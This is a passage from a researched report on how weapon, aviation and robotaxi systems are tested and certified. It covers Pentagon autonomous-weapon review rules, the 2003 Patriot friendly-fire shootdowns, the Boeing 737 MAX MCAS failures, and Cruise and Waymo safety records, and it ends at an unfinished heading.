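The exemption for defensive weapons exists because an operator on a ship under attack from twenty missiles has no time to choose each target, and because the targets are usually uncrewed. But the exemption assumes that the weapon can distinguish a missile from a crewed aircraft.

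In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews at the request of any of the four officials who conduct them. The waiver clause does not cover the section on testing, so a service with a waiver still formally has to test its weapon thoroughly, but the senior officials no longer have to check that it did.

The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and state its reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. The Pentagon doesn't have to report that a waiver has outlasted that duration. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring this too, since a temporary waiver could otherwise continue for years with little scrutiny.

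### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 it hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between those dates, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and damaged it.

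A British inquiry found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The designers had set broad criteria to cover models worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification signal was also probably not working. The battery lacked the codes for one form of identification, and its communications equipment had not arrived, so it could not easily check with other units. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired as they had been trained to.

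The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot missile defence system in January 2005. The system had done well against its intended targets, engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. The board mainly criticised the identification system's poor performance, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and a largely automatic way of working in which operators learnt to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the system was operating among many friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 missions. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

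Testing had revealed part of the problem. According to the board, the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and nobody had fixed it properly. More tests would not have helped much unless somebody had been required to act on the results.

Other parts of the problem would have been difficult to find. Two shootdowns in 41,000 missions is a rate of one in 20,500. By the zero-failure bound, it would take about 61,500 friendly flights without a mistake to rule out a rate that high. Many of the missions never came near a Patriot, so the rate for aircraft that did was higher and easier to detect. But a test with a few dozen friendly aircraft could easily have ended without a mistake.

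Patriots engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so about 18 percent of these 11 engagements were against the wrong target. The system rarely mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, but friendly aircraft were so much more common than missiles that these rare mistakes made up a large share of the engagements. A test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft would have shown a much smaller share.

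Today, a weapon like Patriot would probably be exempt from the senior reviews as a supervised defensive system. The Tornado was shot down even though an operator had the authority to hold fire. The operator had little time and little information beyond the computer's assessment.

### Could the directive set a failure rate?

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, and must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Emil Michael, who negotiated over Anthropic's limits, held that post during the dispute with the company. He was therefore also responsible for overseeing the thresholds that might have answered Anthropic's concerns about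 reliability.

A single maximum failure rate would not suit every weapon. A system that protects a ship from missiles may save hundreds of lives each time it works, while a drone that attacks lorries brings a smaller benefit, so weighing harm against benefit would allow the ship's system a higher failure rate if each failure did the same harm. The limit would also have to specify what failures are counted against, because Patriot would have met a limit of one wrong target per 1,000 friendly aircraft but exceeded a limit of one per 1,000 shots. Enemies also change their decoys, so a failure rate measured against last year's is a poor guide to how a weapon will perform against this year's.

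These objections do not rule out a separate numerical standard for each weapon. The Pentagon already sets measurable performance requirements for individual weapons, such as range or accuracy. At the first review, officials could set the highest acceptable rate of unintended attacks, the terrain and countermeasures for which it holds, and the confidence level. At the second, they could compare the test results with that standard. Testers could fly friendly aircraft past a disconnected launcher, or replay recorded sensor data through the targeting software, instead of firing a missile each time. That would make it affordable to run the roughly 3,000 trials without an unintended attack needed to support a claimed rate of one in 1,000, provided that the recordings resemble what the weapon's sensors will detect in use.

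Officials may also avoid setting an acceptable error rate because nobody wants to sign a document that accepts one mistaken killing in every 5,000 attacks, even if soldiers make mistakes more often. Without a stated rate, officials still accept some rate of mistaken killings, but nobody can tell what it is. If publishing the figure would help an enemy, the Pentagon could classify it and show it to Congress.

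### Cuts to the testing office

In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) from 94 staff to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

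Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The office had more than 200 programmes on its oversight list. If the list stayed the same, the average number of programmes per employee rose from about two to more than four, and employees no longer had the contractors who had done much of the analysis.

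A smaller office does not necessarily mean less reliable weapons, since the services still run the tests. Some of the office's work may well have duplicated theirs, but the duplication was partly deliberate, because a second review is useful only if it covers what the first one did.

The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 then proposed cutting a further two-thirds of the funding for the office that checks tests of autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and integrates autonomous systems. The group had started in late 2025 with $225 million, CSIS reports.

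### The overdue revision

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. As of early December, there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days but does not have to tell the public.

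The memorandum gives few clues to what the new text will contain. It calls for both removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment and testing rigorously, so an official could cite it to support either a looser directive or a stricter one. It uses the international definition of reliability but leaves out the time interval. The omission may be accidental, but nobody can calculate a weapon's failure rate without specifying a period or number of uses. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, which could matter more in practice than the definition.

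Other parts address disputes like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This reduces the risk that a system will stop when a soldier needs it, but not the risk that a working system will choose the wrong target.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter what the Pentagon was considering, and told NOTUS that the department might move too fast to think through the consequences. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version under President Biden, was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The military does have that incentive, since soldiers suffer when a weapon they depend on fails, but it is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians. Even when the victims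 were allied airmen, the incentive did not get the Patriot's identification system fixed in time.

### The testing rules in the 2027 defence bill

Congress could put the directive's rules into law, so that the Pentagon could not loosen them by itself. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill that would do much of this. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write the existing review process into law and add criteria for testing. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or stop an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work against adaptive enemies and are robust enough to minimise failures.

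The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Minor failures are more common than deaths, so recording them can give an earlier warning. If a Patriot battery locks on to a friendly aircraft but does not fire, that should count as a near miss. Units will report such events only if reporting them does not ruin their commanders' careers, and the record will help only if the testers have enough staff to study it.

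The bill might not slow the Pentagon down. The legislators who wrote it largely endorse autonomous weapons and want the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill sets no failure rate, and Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not directly address the waiver. So lawyers could argue over whether the deputy secretary could still waive the reviews once they became law.

The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. This would help to settle who is to blame after a failure, but it would not set how much testing a weapon needs before use. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By early December there was no sign that the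 two chambers had agreed a final text, and the testing provisions were not yet law.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations to begin, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Establishing the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The command would be a single headquarters with powers similar to those of a military service. If it also ran its own tests, the evidence that autonomous weapons were ready would come from the people who most wanted them in use.

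### The cost of delay and the value of independent tests

People can also die because a weapon spends an extra year in testing. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Some in Congress share the concern about delay. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the slow purchase of new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date in six months.

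CSIS makes a fuller case for autonomous drones. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and most depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. A drone that can finish its mission without the link is more useful and keeps its operator further from danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew involved 155 aircraft. A 2018 US government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service also argues that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, delaying it leads to more civilian deaths as well, but only tests can show whether it is true.

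CSIS says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. But it also says in the same analysis that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. The size of Russia's lead is therefore uncertain. CSIS's recommendation is also more cautious than its warning about delay. It wants the military to gain experience in US-controlled training and exercises, which are a form of operational testing.

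Suppose a new defensive weapon would save two lives a month, so delaying it for six more months of testing would lose 12 lives. Suppose also that the weapon might have a hidden fault that would kill one person a month over its five years of service, or 60 people in all, and that the tests would certainly find it. Testing then saves more lives than the delay loses if the chance of such a fault is above one in five. But if soldiers would notice and fix the fault after six months of use, it would kill only six people, and the extra tests would not be worth the delay even if the fault were certain to exist.

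Whether it is reasonable to find a weapon's faults by using it in combat therefore depends on whether soldiers would notice them. Soldiers usually notice when a drone misses a tank, and losing a few cheap drones may be acceptable if it helps explain the misses. But a drone that destroys a civilian lorry may be recorded as a success, because the operator sees an explosion and nobody on the ground checks what was in the lorry. People who know what each target is need to test for this kind of fault before the weapon goes into use.

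Those people also need to be free to report a bad result. A military service that has promised a weapon by a certain date has reason to choose easy test conditions, and the manufacturer wants further orders. The Indian pollution auditors became more honest after researchers changed who chose them, how they were paid and whether anyone rechecked their work. An independent test office offers similar protection against pressure from the buyer, but it needs enough staff to attend the tests and check the data.

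Independent testers, like drug regulators, can also be too cautious, because they are blamed less for delaying a weapon than for approving a bad one. A deadline for their report would limit this, as long as the Pentagon gave them access to the weapon early enough to meet it. In an emergency, officials could field a weapon only for the uses that testers had already covered. For example, they could use a drone that had tested well against ships in open water for that purpose while testers were still checking whether it could distinguish tanks from tractors.

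## Flight software and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the rules for airliners set numerical limits on the probability of failure. A manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, ranks these failure conditions by the harm they could do, and has to show that the most harmful are the least likely. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to accept the analysis.

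| Severity | Effect | Must happen less than once in | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1,000 flight hours | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or weaker control of the aircraft | 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Hazardous | The crew may not cope, and a few people may die | 10 million flight hours | B |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 billion flight hours | A |

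European guidance explains the last figure. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions could meet every limit and still have ten times the intended rate of these accidents.

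For hardware, engineers can calculate whether a design meets the limit. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### What DO-178C checks

Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate of that kind, and testing it against the catastrophic limit would take far too long. Regulators instead accept evidence about how the developers built and checked it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011.

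The software's level depends on how severe a failure it could cause. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Developers must trace requirements to the code that carries them out, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do many of the checks. Higher levels also require stricter testing. Suppose a program moves the tail to push the nose down when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At level C, one test in which all three conditions are true is enough, because it runs the instruction. Level B adds a test in which the program does nothing. Level A requires four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false, to show that each condition matters.

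None of this measures how often the software fails, and DO-178C gives no basis for deriving a failure rate from a software level. When a manufacturer claims less than one failure in a billion hours, it has calculated a rate for the sensors, wiring and computers and is relying on the process for the software. The process checks code against its requirements, so it may not reveal that a requirement is dangerous. If the sensor in the example breaks and reads too high, code that passed all four tests will still push the nose down.

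Aviation's safety record is a good argument for this approach. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. But pilots, mechanics and backup hardware all contribute to that record, so it can't be used to calculate the software's failure rate.

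### What MCAS did

The program in the example works roughly like the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017. MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

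According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, MCAS moved the stabilizer when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed too high an angle. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

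Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not submit certification documents on this change to the FAA, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not.

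### Four seconds to react

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. It reasoned that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull it up, and follow a procedure they already knew for a stabilizer that moves by itself. FAA guidance for flight tests often allows a pilot one second to notice a failure and three more to react. A full MCAS movement took about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move about one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct.

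The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to failures they expected.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the rules did not require it to.

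One slow response does not show how often pilots would be slow, but the limits allow slow responses only very rarely. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew then reacts wrongly. The crash rate stays within one per billion hours only if no more than one crew in 10,000 reacts wrongly. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this would take about 30,000 simulator sessions, each with a different crew, without a single wrong reaction.

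The sessions would also have to reproduce the real failure. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer but left out the other effects of a broken sensor. In flight, a false reading also made the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots.

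Boeing classified an MCAS failure outside the normal flight range as hazardous, a category that allows one such failure in ten million flight hours. It assumed only a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be outside that range, so MCAS itself could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet that limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

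### How one sensor passed review

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. This was permissible because Boeing had classified an MCAS failure as "major". If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design.

Boeing analysed combinations of failures, but for these sensors it considered only the worst case, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. That case was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not redo the analysis after adding it. Boeing therefore missed that MCAS had made a simpler failure, a false reading from one sensor, far more dangerous. It also assumed that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because pilots would correct each in turn.

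After Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, its pilots tried the new version in a simulator and kept the old classification, according to the NTSB. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the version the FAA certified. Boeing had also spread its description of MCAS over several documents, which made it hard for the FAA to see how the parts fitted together.

In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", but the design did not change. The chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but did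 not plan to fix it until 2020.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted, refurbished sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain afterwards reported some of the warnings, but not that the crew had cut the power. The next morning the aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. They corrected MCAS more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people aboard died.

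Boeing had been partly right about the pilots, who did keep trimming the nose back up. But with several other warnings distracting them, they did not identify the failure and switch off the power. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response "turned out to be incorrect", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Their report also faulted the airline and the pilots.

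On 7 November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots how to recognise the failure and cut the power. The agency let the aircraft keep flying, so safety still depended on the pilots' reactions. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off. This crew did cut power to the stabilizer motor, but the nose was still trimmed too far down. They then had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed increases. They appear to have restored the power about half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

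### Training costs and competition

Boeing was under pressure to match the Airbus A320neo, a fuel-efficient rival. Airlines that already flew the 737 could save money if their pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the FAA's decision could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million with this customer alone.

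This affected what Boeing told people about MCAS. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, hours after approving the redesign internally, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Either way, Boeing had a commercial interest in telling pilots less about MCAS, even though its classification of the system assumed that they would handle a failure.

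The committee's Democratic staff wrote that account, and they blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. In *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020), two senior Republicans on the committee emphasised that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions needed to be re-examined. The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process. That finding does not show that the process was sound, because an aircraft can comply with every step while the analysis still contains a wrong assumption about pilots.

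Under the cost rule, a vendor may accept too many failures because other people bear the loss. That explains only part of what happened here, since the 20-month grounding cost Boeing far more than the Southwest discount would have. More likely, Boeing's managers underestimated the chance of a crash because they had strong reasons not to look for evidence that would delay the aircraft or require more training.

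### Delegation to Boeing's employees

US law allows the FAA to delegate parts of certification to qualified people outside government. At Boeing, these people are company employees who check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA first let them approve about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that it met the rules, and later delegated more. The FAA initially kept approval of the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that too.

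In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents who represented the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. At least four employees in this role knew about the slow simulator test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, these employees were paid by the company whose work they checked.

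Even so, most aviation authorities delegate, and with good reason. Manufacturers employ the people who understand their aircraft best. Boeing had about 1,500 staff in its delegated organisation. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of aircraft. If those 24 had tried to check everything, they would have delayed safer new aircraft for years or skimmed most of the documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved, but believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS on the MAX would probably have led to a safer design.

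How much work a regulator delegates therefore matters less than which judgments it keeps. Checking wiring against a specification is a sensible task to delegate, but classifying severity is not, because the classification determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce for everything else.

### The 2020 law and delegation since

Congress changed the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now check the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings of compliance or reviews of safety assessments for critical features of an airliner's design. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with those employees.

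A new law cannot remove the incentive to influence a test. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it used a simulator to measure pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" this testing. Before clearing the aircraft in November 2020, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors and activate only once each time the angle becomes too high.

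The Act set a deadline of December 2022, after which new airliners would need a modern system to help crews prioritise multiple alarms. When two further versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing added other safety features.

Boeing's employees still do much of the FAA's certification work. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had made these employees more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority to do this work for three years from June 2025. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some newly built aircraft, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had taken over this task for the MAX in 2019. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as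 open, including one to update the rule for certifying changes to existing models.

### Machine-learned flight software

Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. The program may consist of a few hundred lines that multiply and add numbers, and a single image may run nearly all of them. Under the coverage test for level C software, that image would then have tested almost the whole program. But the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned in training, and no engineer can identify which ones stop it from mistaking a motorway for a runway.

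Tracing requirements to code is no easier. Nobody can write a complete description of what runways look like, so the training images serve as the requirements. If they include no snow-covered runways, the requirements have a gap that inspecting the code would not reveal.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards new rules. It published a formal proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a discussion paper for aviation authorities, EASA says manufacturers would have to show that their data are accurate and representative, test robustness, declare the system's intended operating conditions,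 and monitor it in service.

EASA (2026) also consulted until 12 August on guidance for more advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. This guidance extends coverage to systems that learn by trial and error.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. It is a plan of work and sets no failure rate for machine-learned software. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard that would fill some of the role for machine learning that DO-178C fills for conventional code.

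Starting with lower-risk uses is practical because testing can show whether a system meets the less strict limits. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a runway detector fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. If the detector ran on 500 airliners for ten hours a day, with its output recorded but not used, it would complete those hours in 60 days. The 100,000-hour limit applies only if a failure is no worse than "major", which may depend on a pilot noticing the error in time. Regulators would need to test whether ordinary crews do notice in time when they don't know that the detector is about to fail.

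## Robotaxis in California and Britain

The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an airliner before it carries passengers, but no federal agency has to approve a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but don't include a driving test. Once vehicles are on the road, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. If it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall, which for a robotaxi is usually a software update.

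### Who permits robotaxis in California

The states decide who may drive on their roads, and California divides the decision between two agencies.

| Authority | What it controls | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Safety defects in any vehicle | After vehicles are on the road |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to deploy | Before each stage; it can also suspend a permit |
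| California Public Utilities Commission | Permits to carry passengers and to charge them | Before passenger service; it can also suspend a permit |

To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer has to certify that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. The DMV can refuse, but its rules set no maximum crash rate. In 2025 it proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles for cars at each stage. Driving that far without an injury crash would rule out only rates above 60 per million miles, by the zero-failure bound. That is about 16 times the human rate in the cities where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the manufacturer's account of its own testing.

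The rules the DMV adopted in 2026 also let companies apply for permits for driverless heavy trucks. The Teamsters union is suing over this, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

California cities cannot veto robotaxi services. San Francisco officials complained that robotaxis blocked fire engines, but in August 2023 the state utilities commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for rides across the city at any hour.

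When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) reports that a law in force since July 2026 lets police cite the manufacturer and sets rules for keeping robotaxis out of emergency areas. From 2028, a company may also have to pay up to $10,000 if its vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The citations could be useful evidence of reliability because traffic violations are much more common than serious crashes.

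### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car started to pull over, as programmed, and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

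Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Pulling over after a crash is normally a safety feature. Testers would have found this failure only if they had thought of a person trapped under the car.

In September 2023, Cruise reported that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers had in San Francisco. That may well have been accurate, but a collision rate does not measure how a car behaves after a collision, so the figure gave no warning of problems at that stage.

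Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learnt about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play all of it, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the end. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA.

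On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission then suspended the permits it had issued to Cruise.

Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in penalties to NHTSA, the Justice Department and the utilities commission. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The suspension therefore cost Cruise far more than the fines. A severe penalty for concealment makes sense because the DMV had no recording of its own and could judge the car only if Cruise told it what had happened.

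### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places.

The company's researchers build this human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own car's miles, so comparing its rate with one crash in 200 miles would make its car look twice as dangerous as it is.

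The researchers raise the count of injury crashes among human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, which tend to be denser and riskier than the rest of the county.

| Outcome | Waymo vehicles | Human benchmark, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
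|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on the counts that treats the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark. The counts include every crash, whoever was at fault.

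The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo vehicles were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

Waymo employees wrote the main studies behind these figures, and the methods have passed peer review. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on another comparison, using insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than the overall driving population.

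The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS researchers assessed 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged 22 percent serious enough for a police report. Of those serious crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo vehicles, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. A Poisson calculation on the 64 crashes gives an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent for that reduction.

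IIHS still needed Waymo's mileage data, and Waymo describes IIHS as a research partner. But IIHS chose its own method and judged the crashes itself, so its result is good evidence that the reduction is real.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

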